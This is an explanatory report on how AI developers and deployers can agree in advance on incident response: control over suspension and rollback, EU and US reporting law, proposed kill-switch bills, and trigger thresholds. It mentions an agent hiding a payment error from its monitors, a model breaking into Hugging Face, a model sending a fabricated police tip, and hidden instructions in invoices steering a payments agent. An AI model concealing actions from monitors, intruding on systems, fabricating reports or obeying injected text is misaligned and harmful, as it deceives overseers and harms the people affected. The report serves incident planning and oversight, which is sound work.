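# Agreeing in advance how AI developers and deployers respond to incidents

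## What developers and deployers each control during an incident

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence rely on a model built by another company. A bank or hospital (the deployer), for example, rents a model from the company that trained it (the developer) and connects it to its own records and software. If the system starts to cause harm, the developer can alter or withdraw the model. The deployer can disconnect it from payments or patient records, and knows how that would affect its customers. An incident agreement settles in advance who does what, so that the two organisations don't have to negotiate while the harm continues.

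The *developer* is the company that trains a model and supplies it to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the model in its own service or operations. The *host* is the company whose servers run the model, and may be the developer, the deployer or a cloud provider. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses slightly different roles based on the EU AI Act. A deployer uses a system "under its authority". A provider develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An upstream provider supplied the part that failed or through which the harm occurred. A bank that builds its own system on a rented model can therefore be both provider and deployer, and the model's developer can be the upstream provider.

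For example, a hypothetical bank of that kind uses an agent, a model that takes actions through other software instead of only producing text, to approve outgoing payments. A developer owns the model, and the bank reaches it through the developer's application programming interface (API), which carries each request to the developer's servers and returns the answer.

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or is about to. In *AI Incident Management*, a presentation for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose separating attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Suppose the bank's agent approves a forged invoice. This is an attack if a fraudster hid instructions to the model in the invoice's text, but a malfunction if the model misread the document. Nobody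 may know at first which happened, but the bank has to stop the payments in either case.

Incident response has five stages: prepare, detect, contain, recover and review. These match the phases in the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), apart from small differences in wording. The framework comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. Preparation means listing every model in use, with its owner and risks, and deciding who may act. Detection covers monitoring, complaints and a first judgement of severity. Containment stops harm from continuing or spreading before anyone knows the cause, for instance by switching off an agent's tools or requiring human approval again. During recovery, responders find the cause, repair the system and test it before returning it to use. The framework recommends holding the review within one or two weeks of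 recovery and looking for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame.

Containment is the most difficult stage for the developer and deployer because they have to act before either knows what went wrong. They often use *suspension*, which temporarily cuts off access to a model or service, or *rollback*, which replaces the current model or configuration with an earlier one. They may have little time to discuss the choice. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that automated attacks and agent failures may move faster than human responders.

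### Who can stop the model

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, RAND and others, lists actions each side can take. An AI provider can revoke API access, isolate the servers that answer requests, return to an earlier version it knows to be safe or restrict what an agent may do. A deployer can contain a compromised connection, disable the affected application and coordinate with the provider. Where the model runs determines how many of the provider's actions the developer can take.

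On its own API, the developer can make all of them, because every request arrives at its servers and it can refuse one customer's requests or everybody's. For example, Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, withdrew its Mythos-class models on the evening of 12 June 2026 and restored one of them, Claude Fable 5, on 1 July. Anthropic's statement attributed the withdrawal to the US government. Customers who had built on Claude Fable 5 needed a *fallback* (an older model, ordinary software or human staff) to carry on the work for nearly three weeks. The deployer can also stop sending requests at any time.

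Many deployers don't use the developer's servers. They rent the model from a cloud company, as customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) do through Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model, AWS copies the software into accounts run by AWS staff, and the developer cannot access those accounts, the logs, or customers' prompts and answers. A developer that wants one bank's agent stopped therefore has to ask AWS or the bank. AWS can itself suspend a customer, and its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists failure to answer AWS's questions as one of the grounds. AWS sends those questions to the email address on the account, so a bank that doesn't check that mailbox could lose its payments agent.

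The developer can still set conditions on the use of a model that another company hosts. Customers who want Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 on Bedrock must let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and allow its staff to review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Under the terms in AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic receives none of that material, so it cannot review it itself.

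Cloud arrangements can vary even between models on the same platform. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment and tells customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts. But for Claude, it names Anthropic as the operator of the model and the processor of the data. The terms also change. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the analyst firm Securosis found that customers could use it on AWS's Bedrock only under a setting that shared their data with Anthropic. By October, AWS was calling that setting "legacy" and sharing nothing. A bank and a developer whose incident plan still relied on the June terms would have been wrong about who could see the data.

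Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. Once the bank runs the weights on its own machines, the developer cannot shut the model down. It can issue a warning, publish a repaired version, take down the download page or invoke its licence, but existing copies keep running until their holders switch them off. If a bank uses the same weights through a cloud company, that company can suspend the service. AWS offers gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models, on Bedrock, but exempts them from the 30-day retention of suspicious traffic that it applies to OpenAI's other models.

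| Action | Developer's own API | Cloud company operates the model | Weights on the deployer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off access to the model | Developer; the deployer can stop calling it | Host; the developer has to ask | Deployer |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Developer; the deployer too, if the old version is still on offer | Host or deployer, from the versions on offer | Deployer, if it kept a copy |
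| Compare traffic across customers | Developer, if it retains the traffic | Host, if it retains the traffic | Nobody |
| Revoke the agent's access to the deployer's systems | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The bottom row is the same in every column because the bank issues the credentials that let the agent into its payment system, and can withdraw them, no matter who runs the model. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that the ability to withdraw credentials without shutting down the rest of the business distinguishes organisations that contain an incident from those that do not. The article offers no data for this claim, but an agent without credentials for the payment system cannot pay anyone. Finding all of an agent's credentials is harder, because agents reach into many tools and connected services. ExecutiveGov's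 *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop doubted that isolating a single machine would be enough.

### What each side can see

A developer with its own API serves many customers from the same model, so it can spot an odd payment approval that may mean nothing at one bank but points to the model when it appears at six customers in a week. Anthropic gives this as its reason for keeping data on its most capable systems, arguing in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that effective detection depends on storing data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets the default retention period at 30 days or more on every platform, including cloud hosts. On Bedrock, however, AWS holds the record and checks it for breaches of its terms of use, which an honest bank has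 not obviously committed when its agent pays the wrong supplier.

The developer also knows things about the model that never appear in traffic, such as what changed in the last update and which tests went badly. Organisations further down the supply chain often see little of this, as *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) points out about AI supply chains in general.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that model providers have more technical expertise, while deployers understand the context better. It adds that providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular combination of agent design, tools and surroundings. A bank that deploys an agent, for example, can tell whether a strange-looking transfer was a genuine refund, and can phone the supplier to check.

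The written evidence is split the same way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the company using the agent holds the audit logs of the systems it acted on. The vendor's records may reveal little on their own. For example, the same article reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and by Anthropic's account the tip went unnoticed for 72 days.

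Only the deployer knows how stopping the agent would affect its business. Saul (2026), who manages the AWS team that helps customers through incidents, advises organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. For the bank, stopping the agent on a quiet day would delay some invoices, but on payday it could leave a client's whole workforce without wages.

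### Why the two estimates differ, and why neither side shows its own

A *private risk assessment* is an estimate of how likely and how bad a harm is that one party does not share with the other. In the example, the bank and the developer have each made one. The figures are illustrative.

| | Bank | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious fault | 1% | 5% |
| Loss to itself if the fault occurs | $2m | $10m |
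| Cost to itself of a stop | $200,000 | $600,000 |

Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of $20,000 for the bank and $500,000 for the developer. Stopping the agent would cost each of them more than that, so neither would stop it out of self-interest alone. The developer's expected loss is close to its cost of stopping, though, while the bank's is far below.

Different evidence can explain the gap between 1% and 5%. The bank may have watched its agent approve payments correctly for a year, while the developer has seen two other customers report trouble with the same version. Both estimates are reasonable given what each side knows. The losses differ because each party counts only its own. The bank counts misdirected money and the work of recovering it. The developer has other customers on the same model, and could lose business with them after a public failure at one.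 Risk tolerance also matters, though it is not in the table. Two companies with identical figures could still decide differently if one could absorb a $10m loss and the other could not.

Sharing evidence would narrow some of this gap, but both companies have solid reasons not to. The developer's 5% rests on internal tests and other customers' experience. To justify the number, it would have to reveal where its model fails, which competitors would like to know, and it might have to show one customer's records to another. The bank's evidence is largely payment data. Responders need prompts, outputs and records of tool use to investigate, but these may contain information the bank has a duty to protect, a tension MeriTalk reports from the NIST workshop. Anthropic met the same difficulty when it introduced 30-day retention. Many of its business customers, especially in regulated industries, found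 it hard to use a model on those terms even when they accepted the safety argument.

The companies also have legal reasons to keep this information private. Gekker and colleagues list liability exposure, antitrust concerns and existing contracts among the barriers to sharing information about incidents. If the developer put the chance of a serious fault at 5% in an email and the fault then occurred, the email would be valuable evidence for the bank in a lawsuit. A precise description of an unrepaired weakness also shows how to exploit it, and each additional recipient raises the chance that it reaches an attacker. These reasons apply even when both companies act in good faith, so a workable plan has to function while the information in both columns of the table stays private.

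### Guidance for one organisation, and little for two

CoSAI's framework is among the most detailed published guides to AI incidents, and it includes a matrix of responsibilities for an incident commander, an AI engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff. When a model has to be taken offline, the commander is accountable, the engineer does it, legal and compliance staff advise, and communications staff are informed. All four roles are in the same organisation, and CoSAI tells readers to adapt the matrix to their own. The matrix has no column for an outside developer that supplies the model through an API, even though that developer may be the only company able to take the model offline for everyone.

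CoSAI's framework covers the relationship between companies in one paragraph of three sentences. It makes providers responsible for model robustness, safety training, server security and standard safeguards, and consumers responsible for prompts, filtering within their own application, compliance monitoring and incident detection. It counts model developers, agent developers and API hosts as providers, which obscures the difference between a developer that can suspend a customer itself and one that has to ask AWS to do it. It assigns detection to the consumer alone, even though a fault common to many customers may show first in the provider's records, and it assigns containment to neither side.

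Other guidance has a similar focus. Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes SP 800-61, NIST's standard text on incident response, as addressing every organisation's own response team. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026 are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concentrates on exchanges among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

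People in the field know about the gap. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues wrote that success still depends on frameworks specifying how developers, platforms and deployers coordinate, with clear handoffs and authority to take disruptive action. In November, NIST published its account of its May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, the account notes that vendors may control both the technical records and the means of repair, and that participants wanted contract language on incident notification, evidence and audit rights. NIST plans further guidance but has set no deadlines for it.

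Nobody appears to have published a template for incident response agreements between AI developers and deployers. Companies writing one can base their internal steps on established practice, but for the steps that involve both companies, they have to borrow from other fields or work out the terms themselves.

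## What the law already requires of each side

The bank and the developer can decide most of their incident plan themselves, but they cannot agree to ignore a statute. As of December 2026, most of the duties in force require a company to report an incident, and few require anyone to stop a system. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to suspend a dangerous system, but lawmakers have postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest. Several American bills would let the government order a shutdown, but none has passed.

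### EU rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including scoring loan applicants and screening job candidates. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out what deployers of these systems must do. If a deployer has reason to think that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products. If the deployer identifies a *serious incident*, it must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's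 reporting duty.

Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, a gap acknowledged in the European Commission's draft reporting guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025).

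Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer is free to organise its own staff for this, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. An incident plan can therefore name the person at the bank who may switch the agent off, and the developer has no say in the choice unless the contract gives it one.

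The provider's main duty, under Article 20, is to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act's rules, and to tell deployers. If the system endangers people, the provider must also inform the authorities and investigate the cause with the deployer that reported the problem. The provider may choose whichever remedy is appropriate, so a deployer that wants the system disabled may get a correction instead.

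Article 73 normally gives the provider 15 days to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely link between the system and the harm. The 15 days can run from the moment the deployer becomes aware, so a bank that waits a week to tell the provider may use up nearly half of the provider's time.

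While investigating, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It is unclear whether this covers a rollback made only to stop the harm. The provider would be safest saving a copy of the faulty version and its settings before replacing it.

The EU has postponed most of these duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Articles 20 and 25 are in the same part of the Act and were postponed with Article 26. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until the other rules apply. Some compliance guides, including Applied Operations Protocols' *Deployer Obligations Apply*, still give 2 August 2026 as the date deployers' duties began.

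Even after 2027, these rules may not apply to the bank's payments agent, because Annex III does not list approving outgoing payments among its uses. They would apply if the bank used the same model to score loan applicants. If the bank had built the scoring system itself, it would also be the provider, and could meet the duty to "inform first the provider" without contacting the model's developer.

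Article 25 partly fills that gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The article doesn't specify which company may stop the model, but it allows the Commission's AI Office to recommend voluntary model contract terms, which would be a natural place to address the question.

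### EU duties that already apply

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have had separate duties under Article 55 since August 2025. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.

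The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta declined.

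These reports go to regulators. Article 53 gives companies that build on a model a right to documentation of its capabilities and limits, but neither article requires the developer to tell them about an incident at another customer. The bank could learn of a fault after the AI Office does, unless its contract requires earlier notice.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require its developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lets the AI Office open a structured dialogue with the developer before it requires any measure, so the power is better suited to a persistent problem than to an urgent one, such as an agent that is currently misdirecting payments. A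 withdrawal would also take the model away from every deployer in the EU, including those that had no trouble with it.

Banks must follow older and stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers failures of a bank's technology whether or not AI is involved. The bank must notify its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report about a month later.

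DORA also governs the bank's contracts with its technology suppliers, who would normally include a developer that rents it a model. Each contract must require the supplier to help with incidents related to its service, either at no extra cost or at a price fixed beforehand. The law leaves the bank and the developer to agree in the contract how quickly the developer must help and whether that help includes suspending the model.

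### Incident reporting in the United States

American AI incident laws apply mainly to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours for reports to law enforcement if the threat is imminent.

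The law covers few incidents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes reportable incidents as those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Roughly, the law treats a risk as catastrophic if it could kill at least 50 people, involve a chemical or biological weapon, or cause more than $1 billion in theft or damage. The bank's illustrative loss of $2m is one five-hundredth of that sum. The bank also could not count on reading any report the developer filed, because the California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

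New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter reporting period of 72 hours and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has a similar law. None of the three laws gives deployers a general duty to report a faulty model or a right to be told about one.

Congress could still change these deadlines. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that, as introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new substantive incident-reporting obligations on AI developers. In November one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal standard, but no new bill text has followed. An agreement that refers to "the shortest applicable deadline" would hold up better in either case than one that copies the current deadlines.

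### Proposals for a government shutdown power

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed of the federal bills. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that operate an AI system trained with more than $100 million of computing power, offer it to others through an API or hosted service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A large developer would meet these conditions and a cloud host might, but a bank using an agent only for its own payments would not.

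Companies covered by the Act would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off particular users and shut the model down. They would also have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These include unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Some conduct would count regardless of the loss, such as a system concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism. If the bank's agent hid a $2m error from its monitoring software, the developer might have to report the incident.

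After a covered incident, the department could order a proportionate response. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself, and that the order could first require it to limit access or disable one capability. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill would give deployers little more than a notice. The developer would have to tell operators and users about the order and its effect on them "to the extent practicable". Only the company under the order could ask the department to reconsider. It would have 48 hours to do so, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would then have five days to answer, and an unanswered request would count as refused. A bank would therefore need a fallback that could last at least a week, because even a successful request could take 48 hours to file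 and five days to decide.

The other federal proposals are less developed:

- The AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models to have a kill switch but leave its use to their developers. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator John Kennedy's attempt to fast-track it on 16 September. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.
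- The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in September, would have NIST develop standards for finding and controlling agents. It is closer to deployers' needs, since Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) presents it as a way for businesses to see and stop agents inside their own networks.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes it.

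California has gone further in planning such a power, but not in enacting it. Governor Gavin Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 told officials and outside experts to study an emergency shutoff. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order did not require companies to install one. The resulting report, published in November, recommends that the state be able to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. Developers could challenge the order in court, but it would take effect immediately.

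The same report would cut the period for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. All of these changes need legislation. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare (CalMatters, *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws*, 2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law.

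### The case for a shutdown power, and the objections

One endorsement in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Ted Lieu's office, says that no law ensures the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Developers can usually already shut down models that run on their own servers, as Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in June 2026 illustrates. Supporters' stronger argument concerns a company that can stop its model but refuses, which is the case California's proposed power is meant to address.

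In the illustrative case, the developer could easily refuse to stop the agent, because stopping it would cost the developer more than its expected loss from carrying on. Neither figure includes harm to the bank's customers or anyone else. A public authority could count those losses, but all the current proposals set their thresholds so high that it would rarely do so for one bank's payments.

Opponents worry that shutting down a model would disrupt other services. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act's revenue and computing thresholds would exempt most makers of such software, but their products would still fail if they relied on a model that the government ordered offline. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch could itself cause economic harm if officials used it too aggressively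 or without clear standards. The bill requires orders to be proportionate and asks regulators to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and moves to backup systems, but it does not require anyone to provide a backup for users such as banks.

A second objection is that a kill switch may not reach all the AI it is meant to stop. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security company, points out that AI runs on phones, laptops and many networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This objection applies mainly to downloaded weights, which no order to the developer can recall, and much less to a model on one company's servers. The Kill Switch Act also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast raises the possibility that the bill would not have covered the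 event that prompted it.

On balance, the case for a government power is strongest for catastrophic failures of centrally hosted models, where delay could harm many people who have no contract with the developer. Such a power would help much less with ordinary incidents, for which deployers are poorly prepared. The software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals, and 79% said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

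### One incident, several deadlines

The table gives the main duties as they stood in early December 2026. "Authority" means the market surveillance authority.

| Rule | Status | Who must act | Who must be told | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Deployer suspends a dangerous high-risk system | For a serious incident: provider first, then importer or distributor and authority | Immediately |
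| AI Act, Article 20 | Same | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls | Deployers; also the authority if people are at risk | Immediately |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply | Provider reports and investigates | Authority | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Developer of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code |
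| DORA | In force | Bank | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness |
| California SB 53 | In force | Developer | Office of Emergency Services; law enforcement if the threat is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Developer | New York State | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Large developer or host | Homeland Security | 15 days |

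Suppose the bank is in the EU, and the developer, in California, has signed the Code of Practice and supplies a model with systemic risk. The bank finds that its agent has paid $2m against forged invoices, so it revokes the agent's credentials. No AI statute in force requires the bank to do this, so the two companies have to agree on what evidence should trigger a revocation and who carries it out.

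The bank's 24-hour limit under DORA for notifying its supervisor is already running. At 11 a.m. the bank classifies the incident as major, which gives it until 3 p.m. to send the notification. It calls the developer at noon. DORA sets no deadline for that call, so the agreement should set one, especially because the bank's intermediate report is due by 3 p.m. on Thursday and may need facts about the model that only the developer has.

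The developer's deadline also runs from the noon call, because the code counts from when a signatory learns that its model was involved. If a fraudster hid instructions in the invoices and this amounts to a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must report to the AI Office by noon on Saturday. If the model misread the documents and the loss counts as serious harm to property, the developer has until the Tuesday of the third week. If the incident is neither, the developer does not have to report it to the AI Office. The companies may not know by Saturday which of these applies, and they could easily give two regulators different accounts. They can agree to work to the earlier deadline, share the factual part of each report with each other before sending it, and state where they disagree.

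SB 53 sets no deadline here unless the incident also involves an injury or a catastrophic risk. The developer may meanwhile find the same fault at five other customers. Nothing in the table requires the developer to roll the model back for everyone, to show the bank that the repair works before payments resume or, while the high-risk rules are postponed, to warn the other customers. The bank and the developer have to agree on all three.

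## Choosing triggers that both sides accept when they judge the risk differently

A *trigger* is an observable event that both parties have agreed will set off a stated action. In the illustrative case, the bank puts the chance of a serious fault in its payments agent at 1%, and the developer puts it at 5%. Neither will show the other its evidence, so they could argue about the estimate for months. Even without a shared estimate, they can agree on what they will do if the agent pays three unknown accounts in an hour.

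### Agreeing on actions instead of forecasts

Negotiators use the same idea in contingent contracts, whose terms depend on what happens later. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can't Agree on What Will Happen* gives the example of a builder who promises to finish a room in two months and a homeowner who doubts it. Without settling who is right, they can agree on a 5% bonus if the builder finishes on time and a 5% penalty if he is late. Lawrence Susskind of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose book the article draws on, argues that such terms let people "live with" their differences. The terms also expose bluffing, because a builder who believes his promise should be happy to accept them.

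The builder and the homeowner are betting against each other. A trigger is less adversarial, because the bank and the developer can both want the same action once the event has happened. But Guhan Subramanian of Harvard warns that in a contingent contract the other party may have information you lack, so a sceptical homeowner may pay a bonus that the builder always knew he would earn. A developer could likewise propose a trigger based on an internal measurement that it knows will almost never reach the agreed level, so the bank should be wary of any trigger it cannot check.

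AI developers have made similar conditional promises about their own models. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready. In his main example, the capability is advising a novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. People who expect such a model soon can accept this commitment, and so can people who doubt one will ever exist, because they expect it to require little more than testing. Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends a similar design for governments, in which predefined conditions automatically activate emergency powers.

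Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that followed. The commitments proved hard to apply. When Anthropic (2026) restructured its policy in February, it said that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

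Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. He also worries that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording and ignore its purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

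The bank and the developer can avoid some of this trouble by choosing a trigger that appears in a log, such as a payment to an account missing from the supplier list. That is easier to settle than whether a model has become dangerous, which experts can dispute for months. A contract can also require both companies to approve any change, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone.

### When stopping is worth the cost

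Each company can work out privately how likely a fault would have to be before it wanted the agent stopped. Stopping makes financial sense when the expected loss is greater than the cost of stopping. If *p* is the probability of a fault, *L* the loss it would cause and *C* the cost of a stop, the condition is:

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

The ratio *C* / *L* is the *action threshold*, the lowest probability of harm at which stopping the system is worth its cost to a given party. In the illustrative figures, a stop costs the bank $200,000 and a fault would cost it $2m, so its threshold is 10%. The developer's figures are $600,000 and $10m, so its threshold is 6%. Their estimates of the probability of harm, 1% and 5%, are both below these thresholds, so neither would stop the agent.

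This calculation assumes that a stop prevents the whole loss. If half the money would be gone before anyone could act, a stop would save only half as much, and the thresholds would double to 20% and 12%. Slow responders therefore need stronger evidence before a stop is worthwhile, and more money may be lost while they wait for it.

The thresholds also leave out risk tolerance and harm to other people. Counting either would probably lower them.

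### How an alarm changes both estimates

Suppose the companies install an alarm that compares the agent's approvals with supplier records. In this illustration it goes off for 90% of serious faults, but also 5% of the time when there is no fault. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of a fault once the alarm has gone off:

P(fault, given an alarm) = 0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*))

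Out of 10,000 agents like the bank's, the bank would expect 100 to be faulty, and the alarm would go off for 90 of those. It would also go off for 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. So 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be real. The developer would expect 500 agents to be faulty. That gives 450 real alarms and 475 false ones, so about 49% would be real.

The alarm raises the two companies' estimates from 1% and 5% to 15% and 49%. The estimates are now further apart, but each is above that company's threshold, so both companies would stop the agent. If the alarm stays silent, the estimates fall to about 0.1% and 0.6%, and both companies would let it keep running.

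| Illustrative figures | Bank | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 10% | 6% |
| Estimate with no alarm installed | 1%: carry on | 5%: carry on |
| After an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate | 15%: stop | 49%: stop |
| After an alarm with a 20% false-alarm rate | 4%: carry on | 19%: stop |

The bank estimates that 85% of these stops would be unnecessary. It should still accept them, because a stop costs $200,000, while a roughly 15% chance of losing $2m is an expected loss of about $308,000. The bank's managers need to understand this beforehand, or they may conclude after three false alarms that the trigger is broken and start ignoring it.

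The companies must still agree on how accurate the alarm is. If the bank suspects that the true false-alarm rate is 20%, they will be arguing about probabilities again. But they can measure this rate together, unlike the chance of a hidden fault, by running the alarm on several months of old payments that they know were correct. The 90% figure is harder to establish because serious faults are rare. The companies can plant forged invoices and count how many the alarm catches, but real faults may not look like the planted ones.

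### When one company would stop and the other would not

If the alarm goes off falsely 20% of the time, an alarm raises the bank's estimate of the risk to only 4% and the developer's to 19%. The developer would want to stop the agent, but the bank would not.

The most direct remedy is to lower the alarm's false-alarm rate. If the alarm still catches 90% of faults, the bank will act on it as long as that rate is no higher than about 8%. The developer would tolerate a rate as high as 74%, because its estimate of the risk starts just below the threshold at which it would act. The companies therefore have to design the alarm to satisfy the bank, and the developer will accept any alarm that does.

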